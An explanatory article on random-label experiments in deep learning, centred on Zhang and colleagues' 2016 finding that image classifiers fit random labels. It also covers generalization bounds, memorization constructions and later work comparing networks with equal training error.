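# Random-label experiments and what equal training loss conceals

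## What a training loss measures and what it leaves open

Researchers use random-label experiments to study how neural networks learn. They take an ordinary set of labeled examples, replace the correct labels with random ones, and train a network on the result. Nothing in the examples predicts these labels, so the network can reproduce them only by memorizing them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the method well known with image classifiers that reached zero or near-zero error on random labels.

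The finding matters because training loss is the standard measure of progress in training, yet a network that has memorized its examples can finish with the same loss as one that has learned a pattern in them. Researchers have since tried to tell the two apart by testing them on new examples, tracking how training proceeds, and examining or editing their internals.

### Loss and error

A labeled dataset is a list of inputs, each paired with a label. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version used in the yearly competition, which has over a million photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each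 labeled by hand with one of 1,000 categories.

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. A neural network is a classifier with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The values of the weights determine the network's answer to every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) likewise say that each setting of the weights determines a classifier, and they describe learning as finding a good setting.

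Finding one requires a measure of how badly the current setting does, and for classifiers the usual measure is cross-entropy. The network computes one score per class, z₁, z₂ and so on, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one: p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The penalty on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. With equal probability on each of ten classes the penalty is log 10, about 2.30. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. The training loss is the average penalty over the n training examples,

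L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

where w stands for the weights, xᵢ for the i-th input and yᵢ for its label.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the training loss in small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, finds the direction in which changing the weights reduces the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. For CIFAR-10, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, used batches of 128 images and 350 passes through the data, or roughly 137,000 steps.

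Training error is a cruder measure, the share of training examples for which the model's most probable class is wrong. It is usually what people care about, but SGD can't minimize it directly because a tiny change to a weight almost never changes any predicted label, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) therefore treat cross-entropy as a smooth surrogate for the error.

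The stand-in and the real thing can come apart. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 on a picture of a cat, and every other class less, the prediction is correct and still costs 0.92. In the other direction, an average loss of 0.001 over 50,000 images leaves room in principle for 72 wrong predictions. (A wrong prediction means the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so each mistake costs at least log 2.)

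Training error can be exactly zero, but cross-entropy can't, because softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only when the correct class's score is infinitely far above the rest. With ten classes and equal scores for the nine wrong ones, a lead of 9.1 brings the loss on an example down to 0.001, and a lead of 16 brings it down to a millionth. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analyzed how this affects training in the simplest case, a linear classifier on data that such a classifier can separate perfectly. Over t steps of gradient descent, the loss falls toward zero roughly as 1/t, and the weights grow without limit, like log t.

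In this literature, "zero loss" usually means zero training error together with a very small loss. In *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020), for example, the standard image classifier VGG-16 had 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a loss of about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for a group of networks that includes one with 99.34% training accuracy, or about 330 mistakes on 50,000 images. Training error can also reach zero when the loss is deliberately kept from approaching zero. Ishida and colleagues do this by replacing the loss J with |J − b| + b, which pushes the loss back up whenever it falls below a chosen level b, and they report better performance on new examples.

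### Examples held back

Neither number measures how the network does on inputs outside the training set. To measure that, researchers set some examples aside before training and count the network's mistakes on them afterwards, which gives the test error. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The test error minus the training error is the generalization gap. A network interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. Its training error is then zero, so its generalization gap equals its test error.

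*Generalization*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes two students who prepare for an exam using previous years' papers. One memorizes all the answers, so she scores 100% if the old questions come up again but may freeze on a new one. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and scores about 90% on both old and new questions, which is lower than the memorizer's score on the old ones.

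(Usage varies, and anyone who goes on to the original papers should watch for it. The textbook's "training error" is an average loss. Zhang and colleagues call the gap "generalization error", and Ishida and colleagues define the gap by losses instead of errors.)

### Addition modulo 5

We can count everything in a very small task. The inputs are pairs of whole numbers a and b from 0 to 4, and the label is the remainder when a + b is divided by 5, so 3 and 4 give 2. There are 25 pairs. Suppose training uses the 15 pairs whose labels are filled in below and holds back the ten left blank.

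| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | – | 2 | – | 4 |
| **1** | – | 2 | – | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | – | 0 | – |
| **3** | 3 | – | 0 | 1 | – |
| **4** | – | 0 | 1 | – | 3 |

One solution is a table with these 15 entries that returns 0 for any pair it doesn't contain. Another is the rule itself. Both have a training error of zero. If both put a probability of 0.999 on their answers, both have a training loss of 0.001 as well, with no difference in any later digit. On the ten blanks the rule is right every time and the table is wrong every time. (The split keeps all five pairs with the answer 0 in the training set, so the default answer never succeeds by luck.)

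The table is a lookup-table solution because it stores input-label pairs separately, and no pair carries any information about another. A rule-like solution computes labels from structure that many examples share, so it extends to new ones. Some solutions fall between the two. A table that also used the fact that a + b equals b + a could fill five of the ten blanks from their mirror images (0 + 3 from 3 + 0, for example) and would have a test error of 50%.

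Each of the ten blanks can take any of five answers, so 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 functions agree with all 15 training pairs. Exactly one of them is addition modulo 5. Only 41 get nine or more of the blanks right, and the average is two out of ten, the same as guessing. Soudry and colleagues similarly say that the training objective of real networks has many global minima, most of which will not generalize well.

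SGD does not choose uniformly at random among the 9,765,625 candidate functions that fit the training data equally well, so that count does not predict what it will learn. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of these functions over another is its inductive bias. Since the candidates all tie on the training data, the inductive bias alone determines which one the learner selects.

A perfect fit would be stronger evidence that the learner had found the rule if the learner could express fewer functions. For example, a learner limited to formulas of the form ca + db + e modulo 5, where c, d and e are whole numbers from 0 to 4, can express only 125 functions. Two different formulas of this form agree on at most five of the 25 pairs, so only one can match all 15 training examples, and zero training error proves that this learner has the rule. The number of different labelings that a class of models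 can fit is called its capacity. According to *Generalization*, a class that cannot fit arbitrary labels must have discovered a pattern if it fits the data, but for a class that can fit them, low training error guarantees neither good nor bad results on new inputs.

### Different functions and different computations

The formula for L(w) shows where the freedom comes from. The weights enter it only through the probabilities at the n training inputs. Any change to the network that leaves those outputs alone leaves the loss alone too. (Many training recipes add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and that penalty does depend on the weights directly. It can separate two networks that the cross-entropy cannot.)

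The training loss leaves open what the network does on inputs outside the training set, and therefore which function it has learned. The 15-entry table and the rule differ on those inputs, and a test set exposes the difference. Papyan and colleagues saw a mild version of this in ordinary image classifiers. They kept training after the training error was effectively zero, and performance on test images kept improving, so networks with the same training error were computing different functions. The training loss was still falling during that period, however, so these networks had equal training error but different training losses.

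The training loss also leaves open how the network computes its outputs, even when the output on every input is fixed. For example, there are at least three ways to add two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 4, modulo 5. The first is to add them and subtract 5 if the sum is 5 or more. The second is to place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72 degrees apart, start at 0, turn by a steps and then by b steps, and read off the position. The third is to store all 25 answers. The three methods agree on all 25 possible inputs, so no test of behavior can tell them apart. Researchers have had to read the weights of a trained network to find out which sort of method it uses.

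A low test error is still good evidence against the bare table. A learner that had only 15 of the answers and guessed the rest would complete the table correctly once in 9,765,625 attempts. But the test error can't distinguish the sum from the circle.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much of this second freedom one simple kind of network has. The network has two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no nonlinearity, so its output on an input x is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output and the loss unchanged, because the two changes cancel. But the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x, which can be a very different pattern. As an illustration, they found weights that solve a task optimally while the hidden activations for its items form the shape of an elephant.

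Braun and colleagues show that the optimal solutions with the smallest weights all have the same hidden activations, up to rotation and reflection. They also show that a network can perform well on new inputs without its activations reflecting the structure of the task, but that robustness to noise in the weights requires activations that do. They proved these results for two-layer linear networks and found consistent results in simulations of nonlinear networks.

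*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a case outside linear networks. It constructs a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, and a chain without feedback. The two have identical input-output behavior at a fixed delay, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. Recording from one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

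The researchers also found variety in trained networks. Thirty recurrent networks learned to report with 100% accuracy whether the number of ones so far in a binary sequence was odd or even. The researchers then copied activations from one input into the processing of another, to find the smallest set of hidden units that carried over the first input's answer more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

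### What random labels add

A perfect fit to real labels is ambiguous because the network may or may not have found the pattern in them. Random labels remove the pattern. In the small example, we can label each of the 15 training pairs with the roll of a five-sided die and keep those labels fixed throughout training. (If we rolled again on every pass, there would be nothing to memorize.) Because the rolls don't depend on a or b, a network that gets all 15 right must have memorized them, in the sense that its fit to each example depends on having trained on that example. The chance that the rolls happen to match addition modulo 5 is one in 5¹⁵, or about one in 30.5 billion.

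Before training starts, the experimenter also knows roughly what the test error will be. If the experimenter rolls the die again to label the ten held-back pairs, any function the network learns will be wrong on 80% of them on average. The same reasoning gives 90% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 99.9% for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Training on random labels therefore produces networks that fit their training data but certainly have no rule for the labels. Researchers can compare these with networks that fit real labels equally well.

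A perfect fit to random labels establishes that a network has memorized them, but not how. The network might store something like 15 separate entries, or it might combine features that many inputs share to produce each label. Its training loss would be the same in either case.

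## The 2016 experiment: image classifiers trained on random labels

Statisticians use randomization tests to check whether a pattern in data could be due to chance. Suppose patients on a new drug recovered three days sooner than patients on a placebo. A statistician can randomly shuffle the labels "drug" and "placebo" among the patients, recompute the difference, and repeat this many times. If shuffling often produces a difference that large, the original difference is poor evidence that the drug works.

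Zhang and colleagues trained each network once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data with random labels, and changed nothing else. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), an updated version of the 2016 paper, explains that generalization is possible only with the true labels, so any quantity that measures it must differ between the two runs. Training error, the simplest candidate, was the same or nearly the same in both.

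### Six versions of the data

The researchers prepared CIFAR-10 in six versions:

| Version | Labels | Images |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | original | original |
| Partly corrupted labels | each replaced, with probability p, by a class drawn at random | original |
| Random labels | all replaced by classes drawn at random | original |
| Shuffled pixels | original | pixels rearranged, in the same way for every training and test image |
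| Random pixels | original | pixels rearranged, in a different way for each image |
| Gaussian noise | original | random numbers with the mean and variance of the original pixels |

Shuffling the pixels the same way in every image keeps all the information but destroys the local shapes. Gaussian noise leaves nothing of the picture, so the true labels are as arbitrary as random ones. In the partly corrupted version, the randomly drawn label is sometimes correct, so at p = 0.5 about 45% of the labels are wrong.

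The 2016 experiment used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. The experiment also used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. MLPs connect every pixel to every unit of the first layer, so they don't make this assumption. These networks have 1.2 to 1.7 million weights, or 24 to 35 per training image. For ImageNet, the experiment used the full-size Inception V3.

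The researchers trained the CIFAR-10 networks using SGD with momentum, a variant in which each step carries over part of the previous one (here, 90%). The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, began at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others, and shrank by 5% after each pass through the data. Such settings are normally tuned to the task, but the researchers used the same ones for true and random labels.

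With weight decay, dropout and data augmentation switched off, the accuracies in percent were as follows. (Batch normalization rescales the outputs of a layer within each batch.)

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
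| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3 on ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The small Inception reached 100% training accuracy both with the true labels and with random ones. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%. Both runs had the same architecture, number of weights, optimizer and settings, so none of these can guarantee that a model that fits its training data perfectly will classify new images well.

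On ImageNet, guessing would get about 1,300 of the 1,281,167 random training labels right. Inception V3 got about 1.22 million.

When the researchers corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fit every label, and the test error rose steadily with the level of corruption to 90%. At intermediate levels of corruption, the networks learned something from the correct labels while also memorizing the wrong ones. The small Inception also reached zero training error on all three versions with altered pixels.

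### How easily the networks fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues summarized their main finding as "Deep neural networks easily fit random labels," though how easily depends on the network and the settings.

With random labels, the training loss takes longer to start falling. Similar images have unrelated labels, so at first a change that helps the network fit one image doesn't help with the next. But the labels stay fixed, and after several passes through the data the loss drops quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that training slows by a small constant factor. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (April 2026), the LessWrong author LawrenceC reads this as 1.5 to 3.5 times as many steps. The paper's curves have no error bars, so the order of magnitude matters more than the exact factor. When a reader asked what the results would have looked like if the older theories had been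 right, LawrenceC answered that random labels might have taken about 100 times as many steps, or the networks might have failed to fit them at all.

Random pixels and Gaussian noise were easier to fit than real photographs with random labels, in that the loss started to converge sooner. The researchers suggest that this is because images of noise are already far apart, whereas two photographs of frogs resemble each other, and the network has to separate them before it can label one "ship" and the other "truck".

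Some runs fell short of a perfect fit. AlexNet reached 99.82% accuracy, which means about 90 mistakes. On ImageNet, Inception V3 got 4.8% of the training labels wrong when they were random and 0.47% when they were true. The researchers think better settings would probably have closed this gap, but they did not tune them for random labels.

Regularization made random labels harder to fit. AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on them. The small Inception reached 99.93% with randomly cropped images and 99.28% with random flips and rotations, but only after the researchers trained it for longer and changed what they call the weight decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999. They probably meant the learning rate decay factor, since elsewhere in the paper 0.95 is the factor by which the learning rate shrinks on each pass. The claim of unchanged settings therefore doesn't cover these Inception runs.

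*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the comparison with an MLP, the image classifier VGG and an LSTM (a recurrent network for sequences). The LSTM did not fit its random labels perfectly. The paper also notes that the 2016 random-label runs converged only late in training. It is therefore fair to say that CIFAR-10 classifiers without regularizers fit random labels easily, but not as easily as true labels.

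Deep networks were still easy to train on random labels, even though generalization was impossible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that whatever makes these networks easy to train must be different from what makes them generalize.

### A network that can fit any labels

In the experiments, SGD found weights that fit particular sets of random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that such weights exist for every set of labels in a simple kind of network. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can match any n output values on any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each.

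A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, which we can write as max(z, 0). The network in the theorem is

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n.

All n hidden units share a vector a of d weights. Each unit also has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ, so the network has d + 2n weights in total.

The product a·x turns an input into a single number, its projection. Two different inputs x and x′ have the same projection only if a·(x − x′) = 0, and an a picked at random almost never satisfies that. We can therefore choose a so that all n projections differ. Now number the inputs so that their projections increase, t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, and place one threshold just below each projection:

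b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ < … < bₙ < tₙ.

Unit j is then zero on every input before the j-th and positive from the j-th on, so we can set the output weights one at a time. On input 1 only unit 1 is active, and we choose w₁ to give the right output there. On input 2 units 1 and 2 are active. We already have w₁, so we choose w₂ to make up the difference. Each new weight corrects the output on its own input and leaves all the earlier ones alone, and after n steps every output is right. (In matrix terms, the table of activations is lower triangular with a positive diagonal, so it is invertible and the equations for w have exactly one solution.)

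For example, take projected inputs 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, 0 and 1:

- Input 1 requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2.
- Input 2 requires 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6.
- Input 3 requires 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 6 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10.

The network now fits all three labels exactly. At a new input of 4, its output is 3.5 × 2 − 2.5 × 6 + 1.5 × 10 = 7, although every label was 0 or 1. The network does badly even when the labels follow an obvious rule. If all three labels are 1, the same steps give weights of 2, −4 and 4, and the output at 4 is 3 instead of 1.

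For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000. The researchers cropped the images to 28 by 28 pixels with three color values each, so d is 2,352. If no two images are identical, 102,352 weights are enough to output the class number of every training image under any labeling. Even the smallest network in the experiments has nearly twelve times as many. An earlier construction, by Livni and colleagues, needed a number of weights proportional to n times d, a product of about 118 million here.

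The construction needs a single layer with one hidden unit for each of the n training images, and the MLPs in the experiments had far fewer units. Zhang and colleagues show how to trade width for depth, using k layers of roughly n/k units each, but the theorem still doesn't apply directly to the networks they trained. LawrenceC calls the theorem "pretty extraneous" next to the experiments. It does show that a number of weights proportional to the number of examples is enough to fit the labels. But it gives no reason to expect that SGD would find the right values, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

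### Bounds that ignore the labels

The experiments mattered most to theorists who wanted to prove that trained networks generalize. They usually relied on a generalization bound, an inequality that limits how far the test error can exceed the training error. Many such bounds depend on the class of functions a network can compute or on the training procedure, but not on the labels. Such a bound must hold for both of the small Inception's runs. The gap between test and training error was 90 percentage points on random labels, so the bound must allow at least 90 points on true labels too, where the actual gap was 14.

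Rademacher complexity shows this most directly, because its definition contains random labels. For a class H of functions h with outputs +1 or −1, and inputs x₁ to xₙ, it is

R = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is a coin flip, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and E is the average over all the flips. The product σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 when h matches the coin flip and −1 when it doesn't, so the sum divided by n equals 1 minus twice the share of mismatches. R therefore measures how well the best function in the class fits random labels. If the class contains only "always +1" and "always −1", the better of the two matches just over half of 50,000 flips, and R is about 0.004. If the class can fit every labeling, R is 1.

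A standard bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where the test error is the error rate on the whole population of new examples. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.02. For the class of two constant functions, the test error can then exceed the training error by at most 2.6 percentage points or so. With R = 1 the right-hand side is more than 1, and no error rate exceeds 1 anyway. The bound is true and useless.

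Zhang and colleagues infer from their experiments that R is about 1 for many neural networks. R is defined for two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, but they say the same results hold for related two-class problems. R is also an average over all labelings, while a training run uses only one. This matters little because changing one label changes the best achievable average by at most 2/n, so with 50,000 images almost all labelings give nearly the same value.

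The bound could count only the part of the class that SGD reaches, whose size Zhang and colleagues call the effective capacity. But that part is still rich enough to contain the fits to random labels, because SGD found them. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point from the error rates. If the reachable part were simple, training error and test error would have to be close. Random labels force the test error to 90%, so the training error would have to be near 90% too, but it was zero.

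The VC dimension, an older measure of capacity, is the largest number of points for which a class of functions can produce every possible two-class labeling. The network in the theorem can do this for any n distinct points, so its VC dimension is at least n. By Sauer's lemma, a class that produces more than half of all labelings of n points has a VC dimension of at least n/2. If the networks in the experiments can fit most labelings of their training images, as the results suggest, their VC dimension is at least half the number of those images. VC bounds are informative only when the number of examples is much larger than the VC dimension.

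Uniform stability is a property of the training procedure rather than the class. A procedure is uniformly stable with constant β if, for any dataset, replacing one training example never changes the penalty on any input by more than β. The expected gap between test and training error is then at most β. Because the definition also covers datasets with random labels, β has to be at least about 0.9 for the procedures in the experiments. Shortly before, two members of the team, Hardt and Recht, had used uniform stability in work with Yoram Singer to bound the gap for networks trained for only a few passes over the data.

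These results are consistent with the older theorems, which, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, guarantee good generalization when the class is simple but leave open what happens when it isn't. The guarantee also has to hold for every possible distribution of data, and correctly labeled photographs may be much easier than the worst case. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), informative bounds have to use something more than the architecture, such as the size of the weights, the geometry of the data or the bias of the training algorithm. Theorists then looked for bounds that depend on the solution training finds.

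### Regularizers on and off

Regularization was the other standard explanation. Even if the full class was too rich, regularizers could confine training to a simpler part of it. Zhang and colleagues tested three regularizers: weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or flipped ones), and dropout (setting randomly chosen units to zero during training).

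On CIFAR-10 with true labels, switching off random cropping and weight decay lowered the small Inception's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75% and AlexNet's from 81.22% to 76.07%. For the MLPs, weight decay changed accuracy by less than one point. Architecture mattered far more. Without either regularizer, Inception still beat the MLP with one hidden layer by 35 points.

Regularizers also did not reliably prevent memorization. With weight decay, Inception and the MLP with three hidden layers still fit 100% of the random labels, and the MLP with one hidden layer fit 99.21%. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with both weight decay and dropout fit 91.18%. The researchers conclude that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalization error.

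AlexNet's failure to converge is the one exception to "not sufficient". "Not necessary" depends on what counts as good generalization. On ImageNet, test accuracy was 77.84% with all three regularizers and 59.80% with none, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 14 points to 40. The researchers compare the 59.80% with the 0.1% expected from guessing, and by that standard the network generalizes very well, but 18 points is still a large loss. Data augmentation alone raised the accuracy to 72.95%. It probably helps so much because the person choosing the alterations adds knowledge that the labels lack, such as that a flipped picture of a dog still shows a dog.

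They also tested early stopping and batch normalization, which can regularize a network although neither is designed mainly for that. Early stopping might have helped on ImageNet, where the unregularized network's best test accuracy during training was 63.16%, but they saw no benefit on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figure is somewhat inflated because the best point in training was chosen using the test set. Batch normalization improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 4 percentage points.

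### Which perfect fit SGD finds in a linear model

Networks trained on the true labels generalized even without regularizers, so something else was leading training to solutions that generalized, among the many that fit the training data perfectly. Zhang and colleagues suspected SGD and analyzed a case simple enough to solve.

A linear model predicts w·x. If each input has more coordinates than there are training examples, and no input is a linear combination of the others, then infinitely many choices of w fit all the labels exactly. The loss has the same curvature at every one of them, because curvature depends only on the training inputs and the model's predictions for them, and all perfect fits make the same predictions on those inputs.

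SGD still ends up at one particular fit. Each step adds a multiple of a training input to w, so if w starts at zero, it is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one perfect fit has that form, and it is also the one with the smallest norm |w|. Any other perfect fit is w + v, where v·x is zero for every training input x. Then v is at a right angle to w, and by Pythagoras |w + v|² = |w|² + |v|², which is larger than |w|².

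Take a single training example, x = (1, 2) with label 5. Every w with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Starting from zero, SGD can move only along the direction (1, 2), so it ends at (1, 2), whose norm is about 2.24 compared with 5 for the other. The two fits agree on the training example, but at the new input (1, 0) one gives 1 and the other gives 5. (This works for losses such as squared error, which a finite w can bring to zero. With cross-entropy the weights keep growing, as the analysis by Soudry and colleagues shows.)

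Computing the minimum-norm fit requires only the products of pairs of inputs, so one can replace these products with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and solve n equations, one for each training example. Zhang and colleagues did this for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a Gaussian kernel and no regularization. The table of similarities was 30 gigabytes, and solving the equations took less than three minutes. The test error was 1.2%, and it fell to 0.6% when they first passed the images through a set of standard filters called Gabor wavelets. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 46% with raw pixels and 17% with features from a convolutional network whose filters were random. Models other than deep networks can therefore fit the training data perfectly and still do well on new data.

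A small norm doesn't fully explain the good results, however. On MNIST, the wavelets raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. This is evidence against using the norm to compare fits across different representations of the images, though it may still be useful for ranking fits within one representation. Zhang and colleagues compare the situation with that of the Perceptron, a linear learning algorithm devised by Frank Rosenblatt in 1958. By the 1960s theorists could prove that it generalizes, provided some linear rule labels all the data correctly. They have no comparably complete result for networks with many layers.

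### Reception

Reviewers for ICLR 2017, a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper by Zhang and colleagues scores of 10, 9 and 10, and the summary of the reviews described it as groundbreaking. The paper won one of the conference's three best paper awards and drew more comments than any other submission that year. Thomas Dietterich, a veteran machine learning researcher, commented that he found the results "completely unsurprising" and was shocked that a reviewer thought otherwise.

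Dietterich had a point. Researchers already knew that large neural networks can represent almost any function, and these networks had more than 20 weights per example. It was much less obvious that SGD, with the settings meant for real labels, would find solutions that memorized the random ones within a few times the usual number of steps.

In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) draw a sweeping conclusion from the 2016 paper, that a network's training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about its test performance. That is right for training performance on its own. Someone who also knows that the labels are real, and how similar networks have done on similar data, has more evidence about test performance.

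*CBMM Memo 091*, from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, disputes the claim about classical bounds. It reports that test loss depends roughly linearly on training loss once the networks are suitably normalized, and presents this as evidence that the classical bounds are valid and even tight. Normalization matters because a network that classifies its training data correctly can usually lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its scores, without changing any predicted label. The memo's result therefore doesn't make the ordinary training loss a guide to test performance.

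*Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary that accompanied the updated version in 2021, said that the field still had no conclusive answer to that question. Researchers had proposed many measures of a trained network's effective size, but a large study had found that these correlate only weakly with generalization.

*The paper that killed deep learning theory* appeared on April 25, 2026, and its author, LawrenceC, admits that the title exaggerates. LawrenceC recalls that theorists were cautiously optimistic in early 2016 and expected to find the sense in which trained networks are simple, then derive useful bounds from it. In LawrenceC's account, the experiment ruled out every measure of simplicity that depends only on the class of functions and on data-independent properties of the training algorithm. A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning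 theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC was kinder to theory in general, mainly because of work on very wide networks, but still called the 2016 results "genuinely damning" for the older bounds.

A reader of *The paper that killed deep learning theory* objected that theorists in 2016 already had a way around the problem: nonuniform learning, which a standard 2014 textbook covered. This approach divides a huge hypothesis class into simpler subclasses and gives each its own bound, so a network in a simple subclass has a useful guarantee however rich the whole class is. On this view, the experiment showed only that SGD must favor simple subclasses when the labels are real, and that nobody had yet found the right measure of simplicity. That seems a fair reading of the 2016 evidence, though finding the measure is the hard part.

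## Same labels, same zero error, different networks

The 2016 experiment compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones, so the two runs minimized different functions. The result left open the possibility that every perfect fit to the true labels generalizes well. To test that, researchers scored all their networks on the same labels and steered training toward different perfect fits by adding examples, changing the starting weights or changing the architecture.

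### Extra examples with random labels

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) trained a version of VGG on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with their true labels, plus a "confusion set" of CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The network reached zero error on both sets, so it fit the 10,000 true labels perfectly. Networks trained with larger confusion sets had higher test error.

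The losses were nearly equal too. The researchers kept training until the average cross-entropy was below 0.0001. When the confusion set is as large as the true set, the average loss on the true set must therefore be below 0.0002.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) used a harsher version on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. It added a penalty of −log(1 − p) on extra images, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so the network lowered its loss by getting these images wrong. Ordinary training gave 97.1% test accuracy, and training with the penalty gave 28.2%. Both networks had 100% training accuracy, the same architecture and the same initial weights.

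Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether measures of the weights, such as their size, track the difference in test error. Training with cross-entropy keeps making the weights larger, so a large norm may only mean that training stopped late. To account for this, they divided the norm by the margin, which for one example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For the whole training set, they used the margin that 5% of the examples fall below. They tried several norms, including the product of the layers' sums of squared weights and a sum over all paths from input to output. These measures were higher for the networks with higher test error.

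Another candidate was sharpness, the largest rise in training loss that small changes to the weights can cause. The researchers allowed each weight w to move by up to 0.0005(|w| + 1) and used 2,000 steps of gradient ascent to search for the combination of changes that raised the loss most. Sharpness alone did not track the test error well. A known defect of the measure is that multiplying the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 can change the sharpness, even though every output stays the same.

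Sharpness worked better in combination with the norm. The reason for combining them comes from a PAC-Bayes bound, a kind of generalization bound for networks with random noise in their weights. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected test loss ≤ training loss + expected sharpness + 4√((|w|²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ))/m),

where m is the number of training examples and expected sharpness is the average rise in training loss that the noise causes. More noise raises the sharpness term and lowers the norm term, so neither means much without the other. Among networks with the same expected sharpness, those with higher test error had larger norms.

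The measures did worse at explaining why networks with more hidden units generalized better on MNIST. Beyond 128 units, some of the norms rose and the combined measure no longer accounted for the improvement. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes Neyshabur and colleagues' work as primarily qualitative. It also cites a study of over 10,000 trained networks, in which two measures that combine sharpness and norm had rank correlations with generalization of only 0.36 and 0.40. So a measure that detects 10,000 memorized random labels may be much less useful for ranking ordinary networks.

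Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, independently devised much the same experiment, with wrong labels instead of random ones. They trained a small network on 512 MNIST images and used the rest of the training data as an "attack set". The solutions that generalized badly had much higher curvature in their steepest directions than the good ones, but curvature was little help in distinguishing solutions that generalized about equally well. This result is more favorable to sharpness than that of Neyshabur and colleagues. Wu and colleagues argue that curvature is meaningful in practice because training starts near zero and the weights stay small, which limits the rescaling problem.

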